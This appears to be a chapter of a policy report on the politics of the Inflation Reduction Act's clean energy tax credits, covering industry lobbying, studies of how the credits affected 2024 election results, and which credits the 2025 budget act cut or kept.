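Between the law's passage and the end of March 2025, companies spent $321 billion on factories, power plants and industrial sites, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor*. They had yet to spend another $522 billion on projects they had announced or begun. Only about 38 percent of the $843 billion total existed as buildings and equipment. Companies had opened 2,369 facilities and planned 2,217 more.

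A company can drop a planned project and lose little more than the cost of a site and some engineering work. It has hired few people who might call their representative, and a town that loses a planned factory sees no layoffs. Lawmakers can also cut off only the planned projects, as Kansas did. Juan Ciscomani, a Republican congressman from Arizona, said he defended the credits because many local projects were already under way and "the jobs had been created". His remark appears in Portside's *A Clean Energy Boom Was Just Starting*, a reprint of a May 2025 New York Times article.

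Owners of finished projects vary in how much reason they have to defend the law. A solar farm owner who has already claimed the investment credit no longer needs it, while a developer still planning a farm may need it badly. The owner of a working factory has a strong motive, because the output credit pays for each part sold and repeal would cut the factory's income every year until the credit ended. The factory also has a visible workforce, so the lobby loses a particularly strong defender when a factory is left unfinished. Heliene, a solar manufacturer, paused a planned $350 million plant because its chief executive thought it too risky to finance while Congress debated the credits. Jason Grumet, head of the American Clean Power Association, a trade group, said that companies were neither cancelling projects nor breaking ground.

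In the first three months of 2025, companies cancelled six manufacturing projects worth $6.9 billion. Companies spent $14 billion on clean manufacturing in the same period, 93 percent of it on electric vehicles, batteries and their supply chains, so the manufacturing part of the lobby relied heavily on carmakers that could sell petrol cars instead.

Even finished projects created few permanent jobs compared with the size of a state's economy. Texas had the most, 12,931, or about 0.1 percent of the state's jobs. Those jobs could matter a great deal in a small town but were unlikely to sway a statewide election.

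### Insurers who fear storms and insurers who cover tax credits

Property insurers seemed like natural allies of climate policy long before the IRA, because they pay for storm damage. After heavy losses from windstorms between 1987 and 1992, Jeremy Leggett of Greenpeace tried to recruit them against the oil and coal lobby. Leggett wrote that senior people in the industry feared insurance markets would become unstable. The Irish Times' *Vagueness is credo of High Priest of the Carbon Club* called his success in winning over parts of the industry Greenpeace's biggest coup.

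Some of these insurers did lobby. In 1997 a group working with the United Nations Environment Programme formed an association, partly to give the industry a stronger voice at that year's climate talks in Kyoto (UNEP FI's *Report of the Founding Meeting*). Insurers attended the talks and asked governments to seek substantial emission cuts without waiting for more research. At the next round, in Buenos Aires, they wanted clearer rules for the treaty's market mechanisms and common standards for reporting emissions (edie's *Insurers urge private sector involvement and industry reporting standards*).

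European companies led this effort. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Claims on the Global Warming Debate* noted that most American insurers had been "conspicuously silent" and that only one had joined the UN initiative. A few years later, after insurers had persuaded governments to act on the industry's exposure to terrorism, the initiative's chairman said in a Reuters interview republished by IATP that they must now press politicians for climate controls too. He was still calling for this pressure about a decade after the windstorms, which suggests that losses alone had not produced a strong lobby.

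Transferability created a different business for insurers. If the tax authorities reject a credit after a company has sold it, the buyer bears the loss, so many buyers want insurance. About 90 percent of solar investment credit deals had some form of it, according to S&P Global, although the largest projects usually went uninsured. Insurers that cover these deals depend on the credits for that income. But if the credits were repealed, they would lose no factories and could insure other kinds of transaction.

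The public campaign for transferability came from companies that sold credits or arranged the sales. Axios' *Lobbyists target possible GOP plans on key IRA feature* (2025) reported that Crux, a company that helps arrange transfers, had added two teams of former congressional staff to lobby on tax. ACORE also argued for the rule, and the American Biogas Council brought its members to Washington to defend the credits. Manufacturers had a direct stake too, because they had sold about 70 percent of the output credits they earned in 2024. Axios named no insurers among the lobbyists. Property insurers and tax credit insurers may have lobbied quietly or through other associations, but there is little sign that either group played a major part.

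### The 2023 vote on solar tariffs

A House vote in April 2023 gave an early indication of which clean energy companies could influence Congress. The Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese solar companies were avoiding American duties, and Biden had suspended any new tariffs for two years. The House voted on a resolution to end that suspension. As in Germany, most panel makers stood to gain from tariffs, while developers and installers stood to lose.

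The Solar Energy Industries Association took the developers' side. So did building unions, according to the association's *Trade Unions Representing 1.5 Million American Workers Oppose Retroactive Solar Tariffs*. One union leader said his members had never seen so much solar construction work. The wage rules were meant to win this kind of union support, though here the unions used their influence to protect imports.

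The House passed the resolution with 221 votes. Twelve Democrats voted for it against their president's policy, and eight Republicans voted against it. Mariano compared these votes with the solar businesses in each district. Party explained most of the result, but local factories helped explain which Democrats defected. With each additional solar factory in a district, the representative was more than twice as likely to vote for tariffs. The strength of local solar developers was not significantly related to the vote.

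This fits the expectation that manufacturers organise more easily than developers. But nearly all Democrats already voted the way developers wanted, so local developers had little to change. Developers also got their way in the end, because Biden vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him (CleanTechnica, *House Upholds President Biden's Solar Tariff Veto*, 2023). Developers may have had more influence in the White House than in individual districts.

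The twelve defectors are also a small group, and some had other reasons. Terri Sewell, an Alabama Democrat, told Roll Call that reducing dependence on China was an advantage of voting yes (*With defectors on both sides, House passes solar tariff measure*, 2023). The IRA was also only eight months old when the House voted, so most of the factories in the study must have predated it. The vote is therefore better evidence that solar factories can influence lawmakers than that the IRA had created a new lobby.

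This was also an unusually easy vote for Republicans to break with their party. Mariano notes that fossil fuel companies had no clear position, so Republicans could help a local solar business without appearing to support clean energy in general. That would not be possible in a vote on the IRA itself.

### Forecasts of the law's survival

In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal the Inflation Reduction Act's energy credits, especially those behind projects already under construction. Podesta (2024), in *Remarks as Prepared for John Podesta IRA Two Year Anniversary Speech*, cited their letter a week later and predicted that the law would last. He also urged companies to publicise their jobs rather than assume that politicians or voters knew about them. By then, House Republicans had tried to repeal all or part of the law 42 times.

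After Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress that November, most analysts still thought full repeal unlikely, according to pv magazine USA's *Coalition of 17 state attorneys general urge Congress to retain clean energy* (2025). *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025), from Oxford University's Smith School, gave the most detailed forecast. It scored each House Republican on clean energy investment in the district, how competitive the seat was, and the member's past environmental votes. It named 32 possible opponents of a large-scale repeal. Fourteen had signed the August letter and were still in the House, and the other 18 had high enough scores to be included.

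The Republican majority was three seats or fewer, so a handful of these members could have stopped a bill. Mihan and Fankhauser expected the law to survive in an amended form, probably without its electric vehicle credits. They warned that party leaders might pressure even the letter's signers into voting for repeal.

Their data were another reason for caution. Of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most investment, only Mark Amodei of Nevada and Nick LaLota of New York had signed the letter. Hudson, whose district ranked first, had not. The scoring also put Scott Perry of Pennsylvania among the possible opponents of repeal, mainly because his seat was competitive. Perry had led the Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans who wanted to end the credits, and had voted for the environment only 2 percent of the time.

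*How the Inflation Reduction Act May Take a Similar Path* (Hogg, 2025) compares the IRA with the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Republicans failed to repeal in 2017. But repealing the Affordable Care Act would have taken insurance from millions of people who knew they had it, whereas most of the IRA's money went to companies, which made its benefits harder for voters to trace.

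The forecasts also depended on how members would vote if repeal were part of a larger bill that included tax cuts they wanted. Buddy Carter of Georgia had signed the August letter and another in March 2025, in which 21 House Republicans defended the credits and opposed limits on transferability. When Axios asked him that month about changing transferability or capping the credits, he said, "It's not a red line for me."

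## Did voters reward the law? Evidence from the 2024 elections

A company that wants a lawmaker to protect its tax credit can offer donations and arguments, but it has more influence if local voters would punish the lawmaker for losing a factory. Pierson argued that voters can do that only if they notice the factory and can trace it to a decision in Congress. Voters could also have protected the Inflation Reduction Act more directly, by keeping the party that passed it in power.

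Kamala Harris, Biden's vice-president, lost to Donald Trump in November 2024, and Republicans won both chambers of Congress. Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, thought the result dashed hopes for "deliverism", the idea that a party can win votes by improving people's material lives. But Harris could have lost because prices had risen sharply under Biden, even if the law won her some votes in places where companies were building. To find out whether it did, researchers compared places that got new projects with places that didn't.

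### Counties with and without new projects

Suppose the Democratic vote share fell from 45 to 42 percent in counties that got a battery factory and from 45 to 41 percent in similar counties that didn't. The factories would appear to have reduced the Democrats' loss by one point. This method of comparing changes, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the factories, so the estimate depends heavily on which counties a researcher compares.

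*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026) compares counties that received private investment because of the IRA with counties that received none, weighting the second group to resemble the first on average. It finds no consistent reward or punishment from voters across presidential, congressional and governors' races. Earlier research found that voters punish governments for major climate reforms, so a law that pays companies may at least avoid a backlash.

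For the Kleinman Center, Bergquist and Shepherd looked only at clean energy factories. They estimated the factories' effect on Harris's vote in nine ways, using three statistical models and three sets of counties. Every estimate was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

*Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* also covers factories, but counts them from when companies announced them. It matches counties that were about equally likely to attract one. The estimated gain was 0.15 percentage points of the two-party vote, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.4. A large reward is therefore unlikely, but a very small one is possible.

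The new jobs may have been too few to produce more than a very small reward. Ford's battery plant in Calhoun County, Michigan, was supposed to employ 1,700 people, or one for every 78 residents. If half the residents voted, all the workers lived in the county and a tenth of them switched to Harris because of their jobs, her share of the county's vote would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. Ford's joint venture in Hardin County, Kentucky, promised 5,000 jobs, or one for every 22 residents, which would raise her share by 0.9 points under the same assumptions. Most clean energy projects are much smaller. To shift more votes, a project would have to win over people who don't work there.

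### The case that the law won votes

In August 2026 Leah Stokes, who had studied the fights over clean energy laws in Ohio and Kansas, disputed the view that Biden's bet had failed. The law "did, in fact, deliver votes for Democrats", Stokes wrote in an article quoted by Political Wire. Two studies offer some support, but one found a tiny gain and the other a gain only in certain counties.

The smaller estimate comes from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election* compared Harris's share in each county with Biden's in 2020. After adjusting for earlier elections, education, immigration and the local job market, it found that each additional project was associated with a gain of 0.028 percentage points. The median county had four projects, which implies a gain of 0.11 points, or 55 votes in a county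 where 50,000 people voted. Trump's share fell by about the same amount, so the gap between them narrowed by about 0.2 points. By comparison, Trump won Wisconsin, the closest state Harris lost, by almost a full point.

Despite its title, this study produced an estimate only slightly smaller than the one in *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward*. The think tank's result was statistically significant, probably in part because it counted almost 12,000 projects.

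Many of those projects had little to do with climate policy. The count includes roads, bridges and internet connections funded by the 2021 infrastructure law, and computer chip factories supported by a separate 2022 law. Infrastructure projects had a larger estimated effect than factories, and the effect of factories was not significant when the researchers repeated the analysis with White House data. They also had no data on tax breaks, which made up most of the IRA's climate money, so the study is better evidence about federal grants than about the IRA's tax breaks.

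The finding is fragile even as a test of grants. When the researchers used the dollar value of projects instead of the number, the effect was no longer significant. Counties that win many grants may also differ from those that win few in ways the adjustments miss. The reward was also small by historical standards. Federal spending in the 1980s gained members of Congress about 15 times as much vote share per dollar, by the Center for American Progress's own rough comparison.

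Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, expected voters to reward the law more for investments such as a battery factory in counties that had lost factories to foreign competition and might lose others to climate policy. Pike called a county "doubly pressured" if it was above the median for both Chinese import competition between 2000 and 2008 and emissions from large plants in 2012. About a third of the 993 counties in the study qualified.

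Pike also used a different comparison, between counties with a visible project (one operating or under construction by the election) and counties where companies had only announced projects. Pike found no statistically significant difference between these groups overall. In the doubly pressured counties, however, a visible project made the Democratic share 2 to 3 points higher than it would otherwise have been. A survey that followed the same voters from 2020 to 2024 gave a similar figure. In Michigan's doubly pressured counties, the Democratic vote was also higher in precincts closer to a project, as one would expect if the project itself was responsible.

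A gain of that size could matter in a close race, but the law may not have caused it. Companies chose which projects to start first, and they may have moved faster where the economy was already improving. The gain was also no larger in the most heavily pressured counties than in moderately pressured ones, although Pike's theory predicts it should be. Counties whose high emissions came from fossil fuel production rather than manufacturing either did not change or moved towards the Republicans. So even if Pike is right, the law won few votes in the coal and oil areas where fossil fuel companies are strongest.

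### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Projects counted | Compared with | Effect on the Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Private investment due to the IRA | Weighted counties with no investment | No consistent effect |
| Kleinman Center | New clean energy factories | Similar counties without one | Close to zero |
| *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* | Announced low-carbon factories | Matched counties | Up 0.15 points, not significant |
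| Center for American Progress | Announced projects under three laws | Counties with more or fewer projects | Up 0.11 points with four projects |
| Pike | Projects operating or under construction | Counties with announced projects only | Up 2 to 3 points, but only in doubly pressured counties |

An announcement gives a town some news coverage but no wages or tax revenue. A study that mixes announced projects with finished ones may therefore underestimate how much finished ones affect votes. The Center for American Progress's estimates became weaker when it added projects announced shortly before the election, which is some evidence of this.

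The choice of comparison counties can also hide an effect. Pike's comparison counties had all attracted a company's interest, so they probably resemble the counties with visible projects more closely than a random county would. But if announcements alone win votes, they won votes in both groups, and the comparison misses that effect. Comparing counties that have projects with counties that have none avoids this problem, but companies choose their sites for reasons that may also affect how people vote. Workers also commute across county lines, so some of the benefit may reach the comparison counties and make the effect look smaller.

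An average can also hide a local gain. If Democrats gained 3 points in a third of counties and nothing in the rest, the average gain would be 1 point. That is roughly Pike's estimate for all counties together, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* reports a confidence interval with an upper limit of 0.4 points, so the two studies are hard to reconcile unless building a factory wins far more votes than announcing one.

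All five studies looked at an election held 27 months after Biden signed the law, before companies had built most of what they had planned. A later election might have shown a larger effect. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing the law earlier would have helped at the two Ford plants, because the law probably did not determine when Ford built them. That argument is weaker for projects that companies started because of the law.

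### Who got the credit for new projects

Votes are a late and noisy sign of what people think about a factory. In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) tested whether people noticed a project and whether they connected it with Biden, two steps that come before voting. They surveyed 5,026 American adults online in three rounds during 2024 and used postcodes to estimate how far each person lived from new projects.

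Only 27 percent of respondents had noticed any new clean energy investment in their community in the past year. The fifth of respondents who lived closest to projects were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed than the most distant fifth in the same state. Living near a factory that a company was still planning or building made almost no difference. People who lived close to a project were no more likely than others to hold Biden responsible for clean energy investment.

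The surveys rule out an increase in credit for Biden of more than about 7 points, but a smaller increase could still have moved a few votes. They therefore cannot settle the disagreement between the county studies. People can also reward the president's party because the local economy feels better, without knowing which law helped.

Overall, 49 percent of respondents thought their governor was very or extremely responsible for clean energy investment in their state, compared with 41 percent for Biden. DeSmith, in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, gives the split by party:

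| Respondents | Credited their governor | Credited Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 55 percent | 53 percent |
| Republicans | 46 percent | 31 percent |

The question asked about "your state", which may have led people to think of their governor. But public statements about the projects also drew attention to governors. Gazmararian and colleagues collected 992 statements by companies and politicians about 327 factory projects and used a language model to classify who gave credit to whom. Governors commented on a larger share of the projects than the White House did, by 17 percentage points. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. *Study examines why Biden failed to get credit for IRA* (Waldman 2026) reported that governors also usually attended groundbreaking ceremonies, while White House officials were less likely to attend.

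When Biden and senior officials did comment on a factory, they mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law more often than the IRA. They may have feared that a law passed by Democrats alone would turn Republicans against the project. Companies commented on nearly every project and most often thanked governors and local officials. They had good reasons, since states had helped with land, permits and money, and a factory has to operate under several governments. But thanking state and local officials may have weakened the companies' later lobbying, because voters who have heard a company thank the governor are less likely to blame a member of Congress who votes to end the company's tax credit.

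Two-thirds of respondents, including half of the Republicans, thought clean energy projects were good for the economy. The White House therefore had popular projects to take credit for, but the study cannot show how much more credit Biden would have received if he had claimed it more often.

### What happened around the two Ford plants

The interviews in Michigan and Kentucky help explain why even very large projects did so little for Democrats. Debbie Stabenow, then a Democratic senator for Michigan, linked the Calhoun County plant to the IRA in one tweet. According to Bergquist and Shepherd, no other federal legislator from either area connected the plants with federal support.

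In the years after Ford announced the plants, the Republicans who represented these areas in Congress repeatedly criticised federal support for electric vehicles, citing Chinese control of the supply chain and doubting that enough people would buy the cars. In Michigan's 2024 Senate race, the Republican candidate, Mike Rogers, attacked the battery plant, where Ford had promised 1,700 jobs. The Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, evidently saw little to gain from defending it. She mostly declined to comment on the plant and won anyway.

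Claiming credit also carried risks. The press criticized Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, for announcing new jobs that later fell short of projections.

Construction and electrical unions were the main exception. The plants increased their local membership, and their leaders understood that the IRA rewarded companies for hiring apprentices. One leader worried that an early end to the credits for car buyers would kill the electric vehicle industry. But another found it hard to persuade members that Trump would undo policies that helped them. The unions also had few members in these rural areas before construction began, which limited how many local votes they could influence.

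The clearest electoral effect was a backlash. In August 2024, three candidates for the board of Marshall Township, where the Michigan plant stands, ran against the incumbents' support for the project. They appealed to concerns about its appearance and environmental effects, and won by wide margins. This is consistent with Pike's finding that nearby precincts in parts of Michigan leaned towards Democrats, because a voter can vote against a township official for approving a plant and still prefer Harris for president.

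Hardin County had no such revolt, perhaps because opponents had nobody local to vote out. Kentucky had bought the land more than 20 years earlier, and the site is in a community with no elected officials. Whether voters revolt against a clean energy project may therefore depend as much on who approves it as on how many people dislike it.

### Gratitude for a factory and anger at losing one

These studies measured whether voters rewarded Democrats for new projects, but a lobby that wants to protect a tax credit needs voters to punish lawmakers who take projects away. Losing a job may change someone's vote more than the promise of one, and Congress had not yet made any cuts in November 2024. Gazmararian and colleagues suggest that cancelled projects could mobilise people more effectively than new ones did. The midterms of November 2026 were the first national election in which voters could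 respond to the cuts.

But voters also have to direct their anger at the right politician. Ford's layoffs in Kentucky came after Congress cut the credits. People who had expected the plants to go ahead without federal incentives could easily blame Ford, or weak demand for electric cars, rather than their representative.

Companies don't have this difficulty. Gazmararian and colleagues concluded that if clean energy spending creates its own defenders, they are more likely to be organised interests than voters. In 2025, Republican lawmakers had little evidence that voters would punish them for repealing the law, so the industry had to rely mainly on its own lobbying.

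## The 2025 repeal: what the industry spent, how lawmakers voted and which credits survived

Republicans took control of Congress in January 2025 wanting to extend President Trump's 2017 tax cuts and to pay for them partly by repealing the Inflation Reduction Act's credits. They put both measures into one budget bill. Their majority was so small that a few members could have stopped the bill, but none of the House Republicans who first wrote in defence of the credits ever voted against it. The 2025 budget act, formally the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, ended the credits for electric vehicles within three months and denied credits to most future wind and solar farms. It spared several other credits and made two of them more generous.

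### The letters and the first House vote

On 9 March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to Jason Smith, chairman of the House's tax-writing committee. They argued that companies had made long-term plans around the credits and that ending some of them would raise electricity bills "the very next day". They mentioned neither climate change nor the Inflation Reduction Act. Fourteen of them had also signed the August 2024 letter, according to Inside Climate News' *Some Republicans Defend Clean Energy Tax Credits from Trump Administration Cuts*.

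*More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* (Siegel and Bikales, 2025) reported that the signers were warning they might oppose the budget bill. But one of them, Buddy Carter, said the same week that the credits were not a red line. The credits' defenders in the Senate were no firmer. In an April letter, Republican senators John Curtis of Utah, Jerry Moran of Kansas, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Thom Tillis of North Carolina urged their leader not to repeal the credits in full. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so these four together could have blocked the bill. But Curtis pointed out that their letter contained "no demands", according to E&E News' *'Be careful': GOP enters pivotal moment for IRA tax credits*.

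On 1 May, 38 other House Republicans signed a call for full repeal. Only 10 of them had projects funded by the law in their districts, and 28 represented districts at least 10 points more Republican than the country, where a primary challenger is a bigger threat than a Democrat. These figures, from Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, fit the idea that local investment affects what lawmakers say. Exceptions included Ralph Norman of South Carolina, whose district had six projects with 1,933 promised jobs, and Scott Perry, whom Mihan and Fankhauser had listed as a possible opponent of repeal.

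Smith's committee proposed to phase the credits out over several years. In *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform* (2025), a release from the office of the Virginia congresswoman Jen Kiggans, 14 of the March signers now accepted that the credits would end and welcomed "reasonable phase-out schedules." They asked that companies get more time to drop Chinese suppliers, that developers qualify by starting a project rather than finishing it, and that transferability last as long as the credits did.

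A week later, three members of the Freedom Caucus threatened to vote against the bill unless the credits ended sooner, S&P Global reported. House leaders then tightened the bill so that several credits would end 60 days after enactment for projects that had not started construction.

The House passed this version on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, so it would have failed if one supporter had switched sides. Thirteen of the 14 voted yes. The other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but had intended to support the bill. Two Republicans voted no and one voted "present", according to The Western Journal's *House Passes 'Big Beautiful Bill' by Narrowest of Margins*. All three had signed the letter for full repeal.

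In June, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate to soften the bill that most of them had just voted for. They noted that companies had cancelled or delayed more than $14 billion of energy projects since January.

### The case for repeal

Supporters of repeal argued mainly that the credits cost too much. The 38 signers cited estimates of $825 billion to more than $1 trillion over the next decade. In a coalition letter, the American Energy Alliance (2025), which campaigns against clean energy subsidies, put the revenue from repeal at $851 billion.

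The 38 also argued that the subsidies added to inflation and replaced dependable coal and gas plants with unreliable wind and solar power. They took solar's 61 percent share of new American electricity generation in 2024 as proof that the government was distorting the market. They had campaigned on repeal, and they feared that if one group of Republicans kept its favourite credit, every other group would demand the same. The old wind credit had survived this way, as part of packages of tax breaks.

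Some supporters of repeal objected to the lobby. Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a bill to end more than 20 of the subsidies and said energy policy should not be about "lining the pockets of special interests", according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Chairman Lee Introduces Bill to End Biden's Trillion-Dollar "Green New Deal" Subsidies* (2025). Norman, whose district stood to gain from the subsidies, said he did not want taxpayers to prop up any one industry.

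Economists had a more specific complaint about the household credits. In *How the One Big Beautiful Bill Changes Green Energy Tax Credits*, a Tax Foundation analysis, Muresianu argued that most people who claimed the vehicle credit would have bought an electric car anyway, and that the home energy credits went mainly to richer households.

The claim that repeal would make energy cheaper is weaker. Energy Innovation, a think tank that favours clean energy, estimated that the House bill would add $16 billion to consumers' energy costs in 2030. The credits could still have been bad value for taxpayers, even if they lowered electricity bills.

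### The Senate removes a new tax on wind and solar

At the end of June, Senate leaders released a revised bill with an unexpected new provision that would have taxed new wind and solar projects. Projects would have been exempt if their developers could show that their supply chains contained no materials from China or certain other countries. No senator claimed the idea. Brugger (2025), in *The story behind the surprise bid for taxing wind and solar*, traced it to discussions among committee staff and congressional tax experts.

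Developers thought the tax would destroy their business. Even Alex Epstein, a fossil fuel advocate who had urged senators to end the credits quickly, opposed it, because his side claimed to want equal treatment for all forms of energy. But a coalition of solar manufacturers that included First Solar and Qcells supported the tax. *Last-gasp megabill negotiations eased assault on renewables* (Davidson, Cama and Portuondo, 2025) reports that the manufacturers had wanted Congress to keep a bonus for American-made parts and turned to the tax as a last resort. Panel makers and developers had also been on opposite sides in Germany and in the House's 2023 tariff vote.

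Murkowski, Curtis and Iowa's two senators, Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst, negotiated with the leadership during the final votes. Ernst had drafted an amendment to give full credits to projects begun by the end of 2027, but it never came to a vote, according to Latitude Media. The leaders agreed to drop the tax and allow one year to start construction. A project begun in that year could claim the full credit with no fixed completion date, Fortune (2025) reported.

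The leaders made these concessions because they needed votes, according to *Senate leaders scrap new tax on renewable energy* (Cama, Brugger and colleagues, 2025). On 1 July the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice-President JD Vance broke the tie. Murkowski's vote was decisive, but she had bargained over food aid as well as wind and solar.

Of the four senators who had signed the April letter, only Tillis voted no. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) attributes his vote to cuts in food assistance and in Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans. Tillis had also complained about the harm to energy projects in North Carolina. Susan Collins of Maine, who had not signed the letter, gave the loss of energy credits as one of her reasons for voting no. Rand Paul of Kentucky was the third Republican to vote no.

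The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. Two more Republican defections would have tied the vote and defeated the bill. The Washington Examiner's *House hands Trump his July 4 victory* names only two Republicans who voted no, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Fitzpatrick had signed the June letter but not the March one, so all 21 March signers voted for the final bill. So did Chip Roy of Texas, a Freedom Caucus member who had complained that the Senate "totally gutted" the House's cuts.

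Trump signed the bill on 4 July. Three days later he ordered the Treasury to tighten the rules on what counts as starting construction. Developers had long been able to qualify by spending 5 percent of a project's cost, according to EY's *Final reconciliation legislation modifies some IRA energy credits, repeals others* (2025). In August the Treasury ended that option for all but small solar projects. Developers could still qualify by doing significant physical work.

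### What happened to each credit

The changes to the energy credits will raise about $499 billion over ten years, roughly 60 percent of what full repeal would have raised, according to American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions*. The table shows the main changes. Its budget figures come from Congress's tax staff and were published in the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and its second part. They run to 2033 for some credits and 2034 for others, so they are only roughly comparable.

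| Credit | Under the IRA | Under the 2025 budget act | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Full credit until at least 2032 | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 | Saves $152 billion, including limits on other clean power |
| Battery storage | Full credit until at least 2032 | Full credit for projects begun by the end of 2033 | Included above |
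| Factory output | Solar, wind and battery parts until 2032; minerals permanently | Wind parts until 2027; solar and battery parts still until 2032; minerals until 2033 | Saves $49 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Until 2032 | Until 2032 | None |
| Carbon capture | $85 per tonne for burial, $60 for use in oil recovery | $85 per tonne for either | Costs $11 billion |
| Hydrogen | Projects begun by 2032 | Projects begun by 2027 | Saves $6 billion |
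| Clean fuels | Until 2027 | Until 2029, with a lower rate for aviation fuel | Costs $26 billion, including a credit for small biodiesel producers |
| Electric vehicles | Until 2032 | Until 30 September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
| Homeowners' rooftop solar | Until 2034 | Until the end of 2025 | Saves $77 billion |

Most of the surviving credits came with new limits on Chinese ownership, Chinese parts or both. Companies could still sell their credits for cash, except to certain foreign buyers.

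Congress also let wind and solar farms begun before 2025 keep the older credits their owners had planned on, much as Kansas had spared its existing wind farms.

Rooftop solar credits fared differently depending on who received them. Homeowners who bought their own panels lost their credit after 2025, but companies that lease panels to homeowners could keep claiming a separate business credit, subject to the new deadlines for wind and solar. The leasing companies had lobbyists, while most homeowners were not organised.

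### Why some credits did better than others

Partisanship explains the votes better than it explains what happened to the credits in the table. Democrats had created or extended all of these credits in a law that no Republican supported, yet Republicans made some of them more generous. Carter's district in Georgia had seven projects that promised 4,462 jobs, but he voted for the bill because it contained most of Trump's domestic programme. He would have had to oppose the tax cuts and the border measures to save the credits, so his vote is weak evidence of what he would have done in a separate vote on energy.

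In December 2024, Biden predicted that senators from Republican states would protect their new factories. Bharat Ramamurti, who had worked on industrial policy in Biden's White House, later admitted that he had underestimated how readily lawmakers would put their party's line ahead of local businesses. Olorunnipa reported his remark in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*, and found that 17 of the 20 congressional districts due to receive the most investment from the factory credit had Republican members, all of whom had voted for the bill.

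But these members gave up less than the figure suggests, because solar and battery factories kept their credit. Congress's tax staff had estimated in 2023 that repealing the factory credit would save $101 billion, about twice what the 2025 changes saved. A member from a battery district could vote for the bill without ending the local factory's main subsidy. However, buyers lost a credit of up to $7,500 on a new electric car, which reduced demand for batteries.

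A preference for domestic manufacturing fits this part of the table, except that wind parts lost their credit five years early, probably because Trump dislikes wind power. He had mocked wind turbines for years, and Jeff Navin, a lobbyist for solar manufacturers and battery companies, named wind as a particular problem. Trump's dislike of wind explains less about the treatment of wind and solar farms, which lost their credits on the same terms, although he publicly attacked both while Congress debated the bill.

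Republicans often said they wanted power that is available in any weather, and the electricity credits that survived fit this preference well. New nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric plants kept full credits for projects begun by 2033, and so did batteries, which can store power for when the wind drops. Geothermal companies had another advantage, since they drill wells much as oil companies do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former oil and gas executive, defended their credits. But the reliability argument does not apply to cars, and it cannot explain why Congress kept paying for solar panel factories while cutting off the solar farms that would buy the panels.

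Noah Kaufman gives a related explanation in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*: wind and solar power had become cheap enough to compete, while advanced nuclear and geothermal plants were still new, and subsidies for new technologies cost less and encourage innovation. The argument is reasonable, though corn ethanol producers also gained, and their technology is not new.

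Oil companies had a clearer interest in some of the credits that survived. The American Petroleum Institute, their main trade group, lobbied on carbon capture, hydrogen and clean fuels, according to Axios. Carbon capture did best of the three. Oil companies pump carbon dioxide into old wells to force out more oil, and the new law gives them the same credit for this as for burying the gas permanently. The law ended hydrogen producers' eligibility five years early, but two years later than earlier drafts would have. The two extra years cost $3.4 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

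However, lobbying reports don't show which side a company took, and the institute may have had little influence over the fuels credit. Corn and soybean growers also wanted that credit, and they had decades of practice defending subsidies. Congress extended it and told regulators to ignore the emissions from land that farmers clear because of biofuels. Those emissions are the main reason some researchers think corn ethanol is worse for the climate than petrol.

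The need for money also shaped the cuts. Most of the savings came from cutting credits for vehicles, wind and solar farms, and rooftop panels. Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan programme under Biden, argued that the law had become an expensive target because so many companies had used it. But Congress left the nuclear credit almost untouched, even though repealing it would have saved about $25 billion by the 2023 estimate.

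Many of the law's potential defenders did not yet exist. A battery plant that Honda and LG were building in Ohio had hired about 450 of a planned 2,200 workers in June 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *What Does the 'Big Beautiful' Debate Tell Us About the Politics*. This helps explain why there was so little protest, but it does little to explain which credits survived. Hydrogen and carbon capture both had few working projects, yet Congress cut the hydrogen credit and raised the carbon capture credit.

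Most of the credits that survived best had defenders older than the Inflation Reduction Act. Nuclear plant owners, ethanol producers and oil companies had established businesses and long-standing Republican allies. Even the concessions on wind owed a lot to Grassley, who had championed the industry for decades, and to Iowa's many working wind farms. Solar and battery factories are the best evidence that the law created new defenders, since many of them were new. But they also fit Trump's goal of bringing manufacturing back to the United States, so their lobbying may not have been what saved their credits.

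### A record lobbying campaign

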